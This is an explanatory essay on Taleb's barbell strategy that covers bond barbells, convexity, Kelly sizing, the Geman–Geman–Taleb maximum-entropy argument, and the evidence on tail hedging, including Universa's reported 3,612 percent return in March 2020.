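# Taleb's barbell strategy: extreme safety combined with small bets on large gains

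## The barbell in bond trading and in Taleb's books

The barbell strategy is a rule for dividing a portfolio between a very safe part and a very risky part, with nothing in between. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an options trader turned writer on probability, made it widely known through *The Black Swan* (2007) and *Antifragile* (2012). Where nobody can measure the risks well, he recommends keeping most of what you have in the safest form you can find and spreading the small remainder over bets that can lose only their stake but may return many times as much. The name comes from the weightlifter's bar, which has weights at its two ends. Taleb also applies the rule to careers and exercise, and people who work on AI safety have used it to think about research portfolios.

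Bond traders had the word first, and used it for something milder.

### The bond barbell

A bond barbell holds short and long maturities, with none in between. Traders compare it with a bullet, a portfolio concentrated in one intermediate maturity. By the 1970s the barbell had academic backing under the name "dumbbell". *Bond Portfolio Strategies, Returns, and Skewness* (1977), a short journal note, cites three earlier studies that recommended it for banks. The rationale was that the shortest bonds carry the least liquidity risk (the risk of having to sell at a bad price to raise cash) and the longest generally yield the most.

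Traders also like the barbell for a reason that involves duration and convexity. Duration, measured in years, is how strongly a bond's price responds to a change in interest rates. At a duration of 10, a rise of one percentage point in yields lowers the price by about 10 percent. For a zero-coupon bond, which makes a single payment at maturity, duration is roughly the time left until that payment. But the relationship between price and yield is curved. The price rises faster and faster as yields fall and drops more and more slowly as they rise, so the holder gains more from a large fall in yields than they lose from an equal rise. This property is called convexity, and long bonds have far more of it than short ones.

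Take 100 dollars and put 71.4 of them in a 2-year zero and 28.6 in a 30-year zero. The average duration is 10 years, the same as for 100 dollars in a 10-year zero. If all yields move together by a tiny amount, the two portfolios gain or lose alike. With larger or uneven moves they part company (the yields here are continuously compounded):

| Immediate change in yields | Barbell worth | Bullet worth |
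|---|---|---|
| All rise one point | 91.2 | 90.5 |
| All fall one point | 111.4 | 110.5 |
| 30-year up one point, 10-year up half a point, 2-year unchanged | 92.6 | 95.1 |

So the barbell ends about 0.7 points of starting value ahead when all yields rise by a point, and about 0.9 ahead when they all fall by a point. Carpenter, in *Convexity*, a set of lecture notes from New York University, shows where the lead comes from. A zero's convexity is roughly the square of its maturity, and a portfolio's convexity is the average of its bonds' convexities. The average of the squares exceeds the square of the average by the variance of the maturities, so spreading the maturities out adds convexity while leaving duration alone. The bullet here has a convexity of about 100 and the barbell about 260. The standard approximation is

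change in price (%) ≈ −duration × change in yield + ½ × convexity × (change in yield)²

with yields and the result as decimals. It puts the barbell ahead by half of 160 times 0.01 squared, or 0.8 percent, whichever way yields go.

Convexity is therefore valuable even to someone with no view on where rates will go. In *Convexity Bias and the Yield Curve*, a report for the investment bank Salomon Brothers using data from 1995, Antti Ilmanen gives the example of a 30-year zero that yields 8 percent and costs $9.50. If its yield jumps at once to either 6 or 10 percent, with equal odds, the price becomes $17.00 or $5.40. The average is $11.20, so the uncertainty alone adds $1.70 to the bond's expected price.

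Investors know this and accept lower yields in exchange. In Carpenter's main example, a bullet of 20-year zeros yields 6.5 percent, while the matching barbell of 10- and 30-year zeros yields about 6.2 percent. If rates don't change for a year, the bullet earns 0.3 points more. By a rough calculation from Carpenter's figures, all rates would have to rise or fall together by about 0.8 points for the barbell to catch up. *The Dynamics of the Shape of the Yield Curve*, a companion study to Ilmanen's report, found that bullets had earned slightly more than barbells of the same duration over the long run, so buyers of convexity in the bond market have, on average, somewhat overpaid.

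The barbell fails in the last row of the table, where long yields rise and short yields do not. The long bonds lose heavily, and nothing offsets the loss. As fe.training's *Barbell Bond Portfolio* points out, the holder also has to reinvest the maturing short bonds at yields that have stayed low.

Some users of the bond barbell are not trying to bet on large moves. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Schulhofer-Wohl (2025), in *An Asset-Liability Management Approach to the Federal Reserve Balance Sheet*, examined what assets the US central bank might hold against its debts. Some of those debts, such as bank reserves, pay a floating rate, while banknotes pay nothing and stay in circulation for decades. A barbell matches both kinds. In their simulations, the central bank's net income varied about a tenth as much with a barbell as with a ladder (bonds spread evenly over successive maturities) of the same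 average duration.

### Taleb's two versions

Taleb kept the combination of two extremes but defined them by risk instead of maturity, which matters only so far as it affects risk. According to Firstlinks' *Surviving in a fat-tail world*, he introduced the idea to financial analysts in Amsterdam as a combination of extremes, such as long and short bonds, and then told them to put 80 percent in dull, risk-free assets and 20 percent in aggressive ones. Taleb's barbell is built around a floor, meaning a value below which the portfolio cannot fall in one period. A bond barbell has no floor, and the one in the table loses almost 9 percent when yields rise by a point.

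*The Black Swan* describes two versions of the barbell, in a passage that Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the book quotes. In one, the investor puts 85 to 90 percent in extremely safe instruments such as Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government, and the remaining 10 to 15 percent in extremely speculative bets. Taleb wants these bets as leveraged as possible, and suggests options or a collection of small stakes like a venture capitalist's. In the other version, the investor holds an entirely speculative portfolio and insures it, if possible, against losses of more than, say, 15 percent.

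The usual insurance is a put option, a contract that pays when a price falls below an agreed level. Its buyer can lose only the premium, the price of the contract. Suppose an investor owns speculative shares worth 100 and pays 2 for puts at a level of 85. If the shares fall to 40, the puts pay 45, and the investor has 83 after subtracting the premium. Traders call a put like this out of the money because it pays only if the price falls some distance from its current level. It therefore costs less than a put at 100.

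A call option instead pays when a price rises. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Antifragile*, you pay $1 for the right to buy oil at $10 next year. If oil rises to $12, you make $1. If it rises to $110, you make $99, and if it collapses, you lose your $1. This makes the option much more convex than any Treasury bond.

Taleb calls his two versions equivalent, and with options they can be. An investor who holds bills that will be worth 85 and a call on a share at 85 ends up with 85 or the price of the share, whichever is higher. Holding the share and a put at 85 gives the same result. The two versions are no longer equivalent when start-up stakes replace the calls. If the speculative assets lose 10 percent, the insured investor loses about 10 percent plus the premium, while the investor with a tenth in bets loses 1 percent. If the assets double, the insured investor nearly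 doubles the whole portfolio, while the other gains 10 percent. The insured version also depends on the seller of the put being able to pay during a crash, and the investor has to keep buying new puts as old ones expire.

Taleb gives different proportions in different places. When Rhea Wessel interviewed him for *CFA Institute Magazine*, he put the safe share at anything from 70 to 90 percent. He does not derive the figure, which depends on how much the investor can bear to lose. He advised spreading the risky share as broadly as possible, because a very small number of companies produce most of the stock market's returns and nobody knows in advance which ones. He also advised avoiding "lottery tickets" that hopeful buyers have already bid up.

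### The argument against the middle

Taleb's argument against simply holding assets of moderate risk depends on fat tails. A distribution has fat tails when extreme outcomes are far more likely than under a normal (bell) curve. In *How Things Gain from Disorder*, a talk at Stanford, Taleb (2013) contrasted body weight with money. If the heaviest person on the planet joined a thousand random people, that person would account for about 0.3 percent of the total weight. He also showed a chart of the daily changes over 57 years in a portfolio of out-of-the-money options. A single day accounted for 80 to 99 percent of the variation, depending on what the portfolio held.

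Anyone who had estimated the risk of that portfolio from data that left out the one day would have been wrong by an enormous factor, and nothing in the data would have revealed the error. Taleb sees the same problem with "medium risk" in general, because the label depends on an estimate, and with fat tails small changes in the model produce very different estimates. "We don't know what medium risk is," he told Wessel. He also warned against investments whose low volatility is "fake", and cited funds at the bank Bear Stearns that had never had a losing month until they collapsed in the subprime crisis.

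The barbell avoids this problem because it needs fewer estimates. Suppose a model estimates that some assets could lose at most 20 percent in a bad year, but the true figure is 80. An investor who put everything into them could lose 80 percent. An investor with 90 percent in Treasury bills and 10 percent in very risky bets would lose at most 10 percent, however wrong the model was.

The comparison is a little unfair to medium-risk investments, though. Someone with 90 percent in bills and 10 percent in ordinary shares cannot lose more than 10 percent either, because the bills provide the floor. The argument about measurement rules out a large, uncapped stake in anything whose risk has to be estimated, but it doesn't settle what to do with the last 10 percent. Taleb puts it in extreme bets because, once the possible loss is limited, he wants the largest possible gain. That works only if the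 bets pay enough on average to cover their many failures, and Astral Codex Ten complains that *Antifragile* assumes such bets are underpriced without really arguing for it.

Taleb would say that this judges the barbell by the wrong standard. In a footnote to *Antifragile*, extracted in Value Investing World's *Nassim Taleb and barbells* (2013), he objects to people who examine it for its potential return. He regards the barbell as "insurance of survival", similar to house insurance, which nobody buys as an investment. In the text above that footnote, he goes further and argues that anything that removes the risk of ruin leads to a barbell, including the investor Ray Dalio's rule of making sure that the probability of an unacceptable loss is nil. This position is sensible but looser than the rule in *The Black Swan*. A portfolio half in bills and half in ordinary shares would meet the looser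 standard for anyone who could live with losing half.

Slate Star Codex raises a different worry with an example of two bankers. One earns 10 percent a year with a strategy that will bankrupt her as soon as the market falls, and the other earns 8 percent safely. Someone who judges them by results will give the money to the first. Seeing the danger requires some theory of how the strategy makes money, and Taleb is generally scornful of theory. The barbell has the same problem, since somebody has to decide which assets are safe.

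### Barbells outside finance

*Antifragile* extends the idea to any pairing of extremes. The best-known example is the writer with a dull job. Literature is about as fat-tailed as a career can be. In the Stanford talk, Taleb said that publishers would accept about 20,000 of a million novel manuscripts, and that between 5 and 15 percent of those published would make half the sales. Derek Sivers's notes on *Antifragile* quote Taleb's advice to find a secure, undemanding job that ends when you leave the office, such as a civil servant's, and to write in the remaining time. Deep Dish's *The Barbell Strategy* quotes his examples of Stendhal and Paul Claudel, who were diplomats, and Kafka, who worked for an insurance company.

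A salaried job gives writers a secure income while they risk their evenings on writing, so the analogy with the barbell is fairly close. But Taleb tells writers to avoid journalism and university posts because working to other people's standards corrupts their prose, whereas his objection to the middle in investing is that its risk is mismeasured. His examples are also all people who succeeded. He leaves out the civil servants whose novels never found a reader, so we cannot tell from his list whether the arrangement improves anyone's chances.

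His account of his own habits is closer to the original barbell. He avoids a short list of dangers (smoking, motorcycles, any aircraft without a professional pilot) and freely takes other professional and personal risks, so long as they carry no danger of terminal injury. He also applies the barbell to the periods of a life. *Book Review* (2013), a collection of passages from *Antifragile*, includes his remark that Seneca lived an active and adventurous life and then withdrew to write and meditate, instead of mixing the two throughout. It is hard to see what the floor would be in Seneca's case, where "barbell" means little more than a dislike of compromise.

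### Whether a safe side exists

The barbell works only if the safe part is safe, and one can object that nothing is. A Treasury bill is safe if you count in dollars and the US government pays its debts. It helps little if the dollar collapses or a government seizes your assets, and it is no use to someone who is seriously ill and cannot tell good medical advice from bad. Friends in several countries or a trade that people always need may do more than any security to protect you from many of the things that ruin lives.

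Inflation can erode the safe side of a barbell without any catastrophe. US consumer prices rose by about 14 percent over 2021 and 2022 together, while Treasury bills returned less than 2 percent in total. An investor who started with 90 dollars of a 100-dollar portfolio in bills ended with slightly more than 90 dollars in them, which bought what about 80 had bought at the start. The lost purchasing power equaled roughly 10 percent of the original portfolio, as much as the risky side could have lost if every bet had failed.

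Taleb had considered inflation at least by the time of *Antifragile*, where he recommends 90 percent in cash on the assumption that "you are protected from inflation". He described the safe part to Wessel as something inflation-adjusted. The US Treasury sells bonds whose principal rises with consumer prices, but those with longer maturities still carry duration risk. Funds that held them across all maturities lost about 12 percent in 2022, despite high inflation, because yields rose and the longer bonds fell in price. Short-term ones held to maturity avoid most of that risk.

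There are two decent replies to the wider objection. The first comes from Timotheos Patten, who concedes in a forum comment that Treasury bonds are not perfectly secure but says they are as secure as anything we have at the moment. The rule in *The Black Swan* requires only the safest assets available. The second is that the objection applies equally to every financial asset. A collapse of the state would wipe out a balanced portfolio of shares and bonds too, so that risk is no reason to prefer medium-risk investments, where the mismeasured risks are.

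I find these replies persuasive as a defence of the barbell against the usual alternatives, but they do not show that its maximum loss is known.

The 10 percent figure holds in dollars, as long as the issuer pays. A barbell also puts 90 percent of an investor's wealth into assets he or she assumes are riskless, so a mistake there costs more than a mistake anywhere else. An investor can reduce this danger by dividing the safe side too, among short-term Treasury bills, short-term inflation-linked bonds and insured bank deposits, and accepting a slightly lower return.

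## Capped losses, compound growth and the maximum-entropy argument

If Treasury bills yield 4 percent, a barbell with 90 percent in bills and 10 percent in risky bets can lose at most 6.4 percent in a year. For each 100 dollars invested, the 90 dollars in bills grow to 93.60 even if every bet fails. Over decades, however, the result depends on how often the bets pay off and how much the investor stakes on them.

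### Why the floor lasts one year

An investor who restores the 90/10 split every year must sell bills after each loss to buy new bets. Each losing year then multiplies wealth by 0.936, and ten in a row leave about 52 percent of it. The mathematician Michael Edesess points out in Advisor Perspectives' *Taleb, the Barbell Portfolio and Safety-First Financial Planning* (2017) that the guarantee requires the investor to buy and hold. Doing so leaves at least 133 dollars after ten years, but allows only one round of bets. As a compromise, the investor can stake only the interest. With 96.15 dollars in bills and 3.85 in bets, the bills alone are worth 100 at the end of the year, so the investor can repeat this indefinitely without losing any of the original dollars (inflation aside).

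Now suppose the 10 dollars go into a single bet that returns 20 times its stake or nothing. Wealth is multiplied by 2.936 in a winning year and by 0.936 in a losing one. If p is the yearly chance of winning, compound growth g (the steady yearly rate that would produce the same final wealth) follows from

ln(1 + g) = p × ln 2.936 + (1 − p) × ln 0.936

If the bet has a 5 percent chance of paying, the average yearly return is 3.6 percent, but wealth shrinks by about 0.9 percent a year. At 10 percent, the average return is 13.6 percent and wealth grows by 4.9 percent a year. The bet needs a 9.2 percent chance of paying to match the growth from holding only bills. A dollar staked at those odds returns $1.84 on average, so the portfolio needs a very good bet just to keep up with bills.

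Taleb's advice to spread the risky share helps a great deal. Suppose the investor divides the 10 dollars equally among ten independent bets of the same kind:

| | One bet | Ten independent bets |
|---|---|---|
| Growth if each bet has a 5% chance | −0.9% | 2.8% |
| Growth if each bet has a 10% chance | 4.9% | 12.1% |
| Chance needed to match bills | 9.2% | 5.7% |

Spreading the money helps less when the bets aren't independent. Ten put options on the same share index mostly fail or pay together, so they behave more like the single bet. Spreading also can't lower the required chance below 5.2 percent, where a dollar staked returns $1.04 on average, the same as a dollar in bills. The strategy is therefore profitable only if the bets are priced too low for their chance of paying, even though its losses are capped.

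An investor would also struggle to tell a losing bet from an adequate one, even after a career of results. Over 20 years, a bet with a 5 percent chance of paying each year pays once on average, and a bet with a 9.2 percent chance pays 1.8 times.

### How much to stake

The Kelly criterion, which dates from 1956, sizes bets for the fastest compound growth in the long run. It does so by maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth. For a single all-or-nothing bet, Tepelyan and Lam (2026), in *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws*, give the best fraction of wealth to stake as

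f* = p − (1 − p)/b

where b is the profit per dollar staked, measured against the safe asset. A bet that returns 20 dollars when a bill returns 1.04 pays 19.2 times as much as the bill, so b is 18.2. With a 10 percent chance of winning, the best stake is 5.1 percent of wealth. That is about half of what the barbell puts in, and it yields growth of 6.0 percent instead of 4.9. A 10 percent stake would be right only if the chance were 14.7 percent. At a 5 percent chance the formula gives a slightly negative number, so the investor should stay out. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) has the general rule: place no bets if all of them lose on average, and stake something if even one wins on average.

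Kelly's method puts about 43 percent of wealth across ten independent bets that each have a 10 percent chance of winning. A fixed 10 percent share of wealth is therefore too much for one such bet and far too little for ten. Taleb can fairly reply that nobody knows the odds well enough to use the formula. An investor who estimated a 10 percent chance when the true chance was 5 percent would stake 5.1 percent of wealth on a single bet and grow by 2.3 percent a year, well below the return on bills. But choosing a fixed share also relies on a guess about the odds, even if it is unstated.

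The Kelly criterion also clarifies an objection from Nawalkha (2024), a finance professor who argues in *Fooled by the Black Swan* that the pursuit of rare gains leads investors to overpay for them, and that a capped yearly loss can still consume a portfolio. He imagines one-dollar bets with at most a 1-in-10-million chance of winning and prizes so large that the expected return is 900 percent. An investor who makes hundreds of these bets a year for decades still has a better than 99.9 percent chance of never winning, and the losses use up the portfolio. The example is correct, but the investor is staking too much. As Tepelyan and Lam note, the Kelly stake is always smaller than the chance of winning, so it would be less than a ten-millionth of the investor's wealth for each of these bets. Putting 10 percent of a portfolio into them every year would far exceed that limit.

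### What convexity adds

Taleb's argument that options can be profitable starts with Jensen's inequality. If a payoff is convex, its average over uncertain outcomes is at least as large as the payoff at the average outcome. Suppose a share costs 100 and is equally likely to end at 80 or 120. A call option with a strike price of 100 pays 0 or 20, an average of 10, but would pay nothing if the share ended at its average price of 100. If the possible prices widen to 60 and 140, the option's average payoff doubles to 20, while the share's average price stays at 100.

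In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb calls this "the entire point of owning an option". He was answering Jeff Holman, a risk officer at a large hedge fund who had reviewed *Antifragile* critically. In his example, an investor buys a package of options priced for 10 percent volatility, and volatility then comes in at 4 percent in one period and 15 percent in the next. The package pays according to the square of volatility, so the investor profits even though volatility averaged only 9.5 percent. The average of 16 and 225 is 120.5, against the 100 the investor paid for.

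Option sellers also account for Jensen's inequality when they set prices. If the call in the share example costs 10 and the share moves by 20, the buyer breaks even on average, and profits on average only if the share moves by more than 20. Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki (2025), in *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options*, proved a version of this for a simple market where a stock rises or falls by a fixed factor each period. Adding a fairly priced option to the Kelly portfolio left its growth unchanged, because a mix of the stock and a bond can reproduce the option exactly. Options mattered only when the investor had misjudged the size of the moves. Buying them helped if the moves were larger than expected, and selling them helped if they were smaller.

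Fat tails may help option buyers. *Leverage and Uncertainty* (2016) cites work by Thorp and Mizusawa, who found that with fat-tailed returns, portfolios of call options could achieve better combinations of growth and drawdown (the fall from a peak) than the underlying asset. How much this helps an investor in practice depends on what the options cost.

Jensen's inequality also implies a disadvantage for the barbell. The logarithm is concave, so variability lowers the average logarithm of wealth, and with it compound growth. That is why the bet with a 5 percent chance had an average return of 3.6 percent but growth of −0.9. Taleb accepts that average payoffs are not enough. In *Working With Convex Responses*, Taleb and West (2022) write that in finance the expectation has to be conditional on the absence of a "blowup", an irreversible loss. For the mathematics of that condition, they cite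 a paper by Taleb, Donald Geman and Hélyette Geman. That paper makes the most formal argument for the barbell.

### Loss limits under a normal curve

Geman, Geman and Taleb (2014), in *Tail Risk Constraints and Maximum Entropy*, start from how banks and funds control risk in practice. Regulators and clients impose limits on large losses, and the people running the portfolio know little else about the distribution of their returns. Three numbers describe the limits. K is a loss level, ε is the probability of a return at or below it, and ν₋ is the average return in those cases. If X is the portfolio's return over one period,

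P(X ≤ K) = ε and E(X | X ≤ K) = ν₋

In risk management, K is called the value at risk and ν₋ the expected shortfall. Both are needed because value at risk doesn't measure how large the losses beyond it are. In Edesess's example, a portfolio loses more than $1 million only 5 percent of the time, but when it does, a rogue trader has lost $5 billion.

The paper's Proposition 1 assumes that returns follow a normal curve. Let η be the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability ε, let φ be the standard normal density, and let B = φ(η)/(εη). Then the mean and standard deviation must be

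μ = (ν₋ + K × B)/(1 + B) and σ = (K − ν₋)/(η × (1 + B))

For ε = 5 percent, η is −1.645 and B is −1.254. If the loss limit is −10 percent and the average return beyond it is −15 percent, the formulas give a mean of 9.7 percent and a standard deviation of 12.0 percent. If the average return beyond the limit is −12 percent instead, the standard deviation drops to 4.8 percent and the mean to −2.1 percent, so the investor should expect to lose money. With these values of K and ε, the mean is positive only if losses beyond the limit average more than about 12.5 percent. Geman and colleagues compare this to "no free lunch".

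In standard portfolio theory, which Harry Markowitz founded in the 1950s, investors choose among combinations of mean and variance. A normal curve has only those two parameters, and the two loss conditions determine both. The investor can then choose only among assets that produce the required curve, if any do.

This argument is neat, but it treats the limits as exact targets, whereas a real risk limit is a maximum. A portfolio with a mean return of 6 percent and a standard deviation of 8 percent returns less than −10 percent only 2.3 percent of the time, and its return in those cases averages −13 percent, so it is well within both limits. Many other portfolios also satisfy them, and choosing among them is the problem Markowitz set out to solve. The formulas also don't guarantee that the market offers a portfolio with a mean of 9.7 percent and a standard deviation of 12 percent.

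### The most spread-out distribution

Geman and colleagues don't believe in the normal curve anyway. Their main proposal is to keep the loss limits and assume as little as possible about everything else, using the method of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads three times in four has about 0.81. For a continuous density f the measure is

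h(f) = −∫ f(x) ln f(x) dx

and the method picks the density with the largest h that satisfies the known constraints. The loss limits alone do not yield an answer. One can spread the other 95 percent of the probability evenly from K up to some very high return, then move the upper end further out, and the entropy grows forever. So the method needs at least one more constraint.

In the paper's Case A this is the overall mean, μ. That fixes the average return above the limit, ν₊, because εν₋ + (1 − ε)ν₊ = μ. When the constraints are averages, the logarithm of the maximum-entropy density is always a weighted sum of the quantities being averaged, plus a constant. Here those quantities are the return itself and an indicator of which side of K it falls on. The logarithm is therefore a straight line on each side of K, and the density decays exponentially in both directions:

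f₋(x) = exp(−(K − x)/(K − ν₋))/(K − ν₋) below K

f₊(x) = exp(−(x − K)/(ν₊ − K))/(ν₊ − K) above K

f(x) = ε f₋(x) + (1 − ε) f₊(x)

With the same limits as before and the same mean of 9.7 percent, ν₊ is 11.0 percent, and the result looks quite unlike the normal curve:

| Probability of | Normal curve | Maximum entropy (Case A) |
|---|---|---|
| A loss greater than 20% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Any loss | 21% | 41% |
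| A gain greater than 40% | 0.6% | 8.8% |

Case C replaces the mean with a constraint on the average of ln(1 + |X|) above the limit. The density is still the exponential of a weighted sum, but the exponential of a multiple of a logarithm is a power, so above K

f₊(x) = (1 + |x|)^−(1+α)/C, with C = (2 − (1 − K)^−α)/α

This is a power law, the standard model of a fat tail, and a smaller α makes the tail fatter. The right tail is fat because of the constraint, as Geman and colleagues acknowledge. They offer this case for readers who already believe that returns have fat tails.

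### In what sense this is a barbell

The distribution combines tight control of losses with maximum uncertainty about everything else, and Geman and colleagues call this a barbell. As ν₋ approaches K, the left part shrinks to a spike at K, which gives the investor a hard floor. Geman and colleagues note that either of Taleb's two versions of the barbell can provide this floor. Holman had objected that no asset is truly riskless, and Taleb replied that without a numéraire, or unit of account, nobody can calculate an expected return. That is true, but a unit of account does not guarantee that anyone sells an asset that holds its value in that unit.

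But the two parts of the density are sets of outcomes, not the two sets of assets in a barbell. In the example, ε = 5 percent means that one year in twenty ends below the limit; it does not measure how much money is in bills. The theorem does not rule out a portfolio made up entirely of medium-risk shares, because such a portfolio would receive the same density if it had the same K, ε, ν₋ and mean, which are the only information the method uses.

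Under James Tobin's 1958 separation theorem, every investor can do best by mixing a riskless asset with the same risky fund, which the theorem identifies. Geman and colleagues present their barbell as an extension of this result in which the risky part should have as much uncertainty as possible instead of as little, but they never derive a fund or a set of weights. *CAIA's Explaining Why the Portfolio-Barbell Works*, a commentary on the preprint for investment professionals, called the construction "a ramshackle hut" and concluded that the question of why barbells work was still unanswered. That seems right to me, at least about the portfolio claim.

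The shape of the right tail also depends on how the analyst expresses returns. If Case A is applied to logarithmic returns, the exponential curve becomes a power law in wealth. If log returns above the limit average 10 percent, α is about 4.9, even though no one assumed a fat tail. Case C changes even between decimals and percentages, because of the 1 in 1 + |x|. With α = 2 and returns in decimals, a return that clears the −10 percent limit has a 43 percent chance of exceeding 40 percent. With returns in percentages, the chance is 0.03 percent. The analyst has to choose the unit, because the maximum-entropy argument doesn't determine it.

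### Whether the uncertainty is worth anything

Maximum entropy describes what an investor does not know. It does not imply that the investor benefits from not knowing. In the example above, the normal curve and the Case A density are assumed to have the same mean, but the Case A density, which is more uncertain, compounds at about 7.9 percent a year, compared with about 9.0 percent for the normal curve.

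Other ways of handling ignorance lead to different advice. *Robust Utility Maximizing Strategies under Model Uncertainty and their Convergence (2019)* considers an investor who does not know the average returns of risky assets and prepares for the worst case. If that investor cannot rule out that the risky assets earn only the safe rate, the best choice is to hold only the safe asset. With the same information, Taleb's investor would keep 10 percent in speculative bets because he is more optimistic about their payoffs.

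In Case A, that optimism comes from the assumed mean. Geman and colleagues criticize the Kelly criterion for requiring precise knowledge of future returns, such as their mean, but their simplest case also takes the mean as given. They acknowledge that a robust floor has an "insurance price", but their equations don't include one. If puts cost 2 percent of wealth a year and pay back 1 percent on average, the mean should be one percentage point lower. Edesess compares the problem to deciding whether to drive a Sherman tank for road safety.

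The book version of the paper, a chapter in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, doesn't change this. In the preceding chapter, Taleb does address the cost of insurance, arguing that it should never be counted separately from the returns on whatever it insures. He says that without protection many investors, himself included, would have held fewer stocks or none, so the gains on the extra shares belong in the calculation. This accounting is reasonable, but it also makes the case for the barbell depend on what the shares earn and what the puts cost.

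## Whether buying crash protection and long shots has paid

Most of the evidence comes from put options on stock indexes, which have decades of price records. It bears on two claims. Taleb thinks markets underprice bets on extreme events. Mark Spitznagel, who in 2007 founded the hedge fund Universa Investments, where Taleb is scientific adviser, argues that a hedge can lose money by itself and still make the portfolio it protects grow faster.

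### Whether extreme bets are too cheap

Ilmanen surveyed the research on crash protection and long shots in *Do Financial Markets Reward Buying or Selling Insurance and Lottery Tickets?* (2012) and called the evidence "unambiguous". Sellers had earned positive long-run returns in a wide range of markets, while people who bought catastrophe insurance or held speculative, lottery-like investments had done poorly. The usual explanation is that investors like protection, or the chance of a huge gain, enough to overpay for it.

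Option prices fit this account. The VIX index uses them to estimate how volatile the S&P 500 will be over the next 30 days. *Long Volatility Premium* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the VIX averaged 19.3 percent from 1990 to 2018, while the volatility that followed each reading averaged 15.1 percent.

Taleb (2013) replied to Ilmanen in *Letters to the Editor*, signing with his Universa affiliation. He objected that Ilmanen had left out the crash of 1987. He also wanted to count the bank loans that went bad in 2008, since a lender, like an insurer, collects small sums for years and then takes a large loss. His main argument was about far out-of-the-money options. If the market moved by 20 standard deviations, an option that pays only after such a move would return 230,000 times its daily cost to the owner. Taleb concluded that nobody could call selling such options safe without "more than 2,000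 years" of data free of 1987-style crashes.

At about 252 trading days a year, 230,000 trading days is about 910 years, and a buyer breaks even if the move comes once in that time on average. But an event with that frequency could easily fail to appear in any given 910 years. Ruling out that frequency with 95 percent confidence would take about 2,700 years without such a move, so Taleb's figure is reasonable, although he doesn't derive it. His case is weaker for options closer to the market price. By his own numbers, an option 12 standard deviations out returns 5,000 times its daily cost. Its buyer breaks even if such a move comes every 20 years on average, and 60 years without one would be strong evidence against buying.

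An option can also pay before the market gets near its strike. If expected volatility quadruples, as Taleb says it did at least six times in 25 years, the price of an option 15 standard deviations out rises about 3,300-fold. The speculator Victor Niederhoffer went bust when options he had sold rose in price this way, though they expired worthless a few weeks later. Newfound Research's *Tail Hedging* (2020) criticizes many studies of put buying for assuming that every option is held to expiry, which leaves out what an owner can make by selling early.

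Taleb and Ilmanen agreed that options with strike prices close to the current market price, which largely determine the VIX, were overpriced. Taleb thought them "patently expensive" and used to sell them. He dismissed research showing that people overpay for long shots in bets such as horse races, because the odds cap the winnings, whereas the size of a market crash has no known limit. That argument works less well for very volatile shares, whose gains are also uncapped. Taleb said only that owning them differs from trading volatility.

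Ilmanen replied that he had never recommended selling insurance and had reported that sellers suffer sharp losses in bad times. He thought Taleb was treating "plausible speculations supported by anecdotes" as certainties. Theory also suggests that an asset that pays out in a crash should earn less on average, because investors most want money then.

Ilmanen worked for AQR, a fund manager that sells competing forms of protection, and later co-wrote its paper *Tail Risk Hedging*. The paper, as quoted by The Irrelevant Investor, reports that out-of-the-money puts lost money in every decade of a 35-year record that includes 1987, 2008 and 2020. These returns already include any gains from convexity, so Ilmanen seems to be right about ordinary puts. Taleb is right that a few decades of data prove little about the most extreme options, but for the same reason he can't show that they are cheap.

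### How a losing hedge can help a portfolio

Spitznagel (2017), in *Not All Risk Mitigation Is Created Equal*, presented crash protection to pension funds as a possible solution to their deficits. Crash protection usually loses money, but he argued that one large loss reduces compound growth more than several small ones do.

Suppose stocks gain 10 percent in nine years out of ten and lose 40 percent in the other. An investor puts 3.33 percent of the portfolio into a hedge at the start of each year and the rest into stocks. The hedge expires worthless in the good years.

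| What the hedge pays in the crash year | Portfolio's return in the crash year | Compound growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No hedge | −40% | 3.5% |
| 5 times its cost | −25% | 2.6% |
| 7 times its cost | −19% | 3.5% |
| 10 times its cost | −9% | 4.7% |

The portfolio breaks even on the hedge if the hedge pays about 7 times its cost. If one of ten equal stakes pays off at that rate, the ten return only seven stakes, so the hedge alone loses 30 percent. The portfolio can still break even because the hedge pays when the portfolio is small. Gaining ten percentage points in a year that would have left 60 cents on the dollar raises final wealth by a sixth, while losing ten points in a year that would have left $1.10 lowers it by only an eleventh.

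The argument is correct, but the break-even price depends on how often crashes happen. If stocks fell by 40 percent once in 20 years instead of once in ten, the hedge would have to pay about 17 times its cost to break even.

Investors can also limit drawdowns by owning less stock, which AQR's *Pathetic Protection* recommends over the typical use of puts. In the ten-year example, a portfolio half in stocks and half in bills yielding 3 percent would lose about 19 percent in the crash year and grow by 3.7 percent a year. The hedge would need to pay 7.4 times its cost to match that.

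Universa recommends a mix of 96.7 percent stocks and 3.3 percent hedge, which is the insured version of Taleb's barbell. We therefore can't judge from its record whether an investor with 90 percent in Treasury bills and 10 percent in long shots would have done well.

### What Universa's 3,612 percent means

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell 12.4 percent and Universa reported a return of 3,612 percent. According to Bloomberg's *Nassim Taleb-Advised Universa Tail Fund Returned 3,600% in March* (2020), Spitznagel told clients in a letter that the recommended mix had come through the month unscathed and would have returned 11.5 percent a year since March 2008, compared with 7.9 percent for the index.

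Institutional Investor's *The Inside Story of CalPERS Untimely Tail Hedge Unwind* reports that the portfolio with 3.3 percent in the hedge gained 0.4 percent that month. If the full 3.3 percent had grown by 3,612 percent, the portfolio would have more than doubled. Both figures can be right only if the hedge earned that return on about 0.34 percent of the portfolio, a tenth of the nominal stake.

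Universa calculates these figures by dividing its gains by "required invested capital", the money needed to hold its positions over the period, according to Bloomberg's *Why One Firm's 3,612% Return Is Drawing the Ire of Hedge Funds*. Boaz Weinstein, who runs a rival tail hedge at Saba Capital, complained that no other hedge fund reports returns on premium spent. Aaron Brown, a former risk manager quoted in Advisor Perspectives, compared this to measuring the return on home insurance. If a homeowner pays $100 a month to insure a $250,000 house and it burns down, the "return" for that month is 249,900 percent, which ignores the earlier premiums and the lost house.

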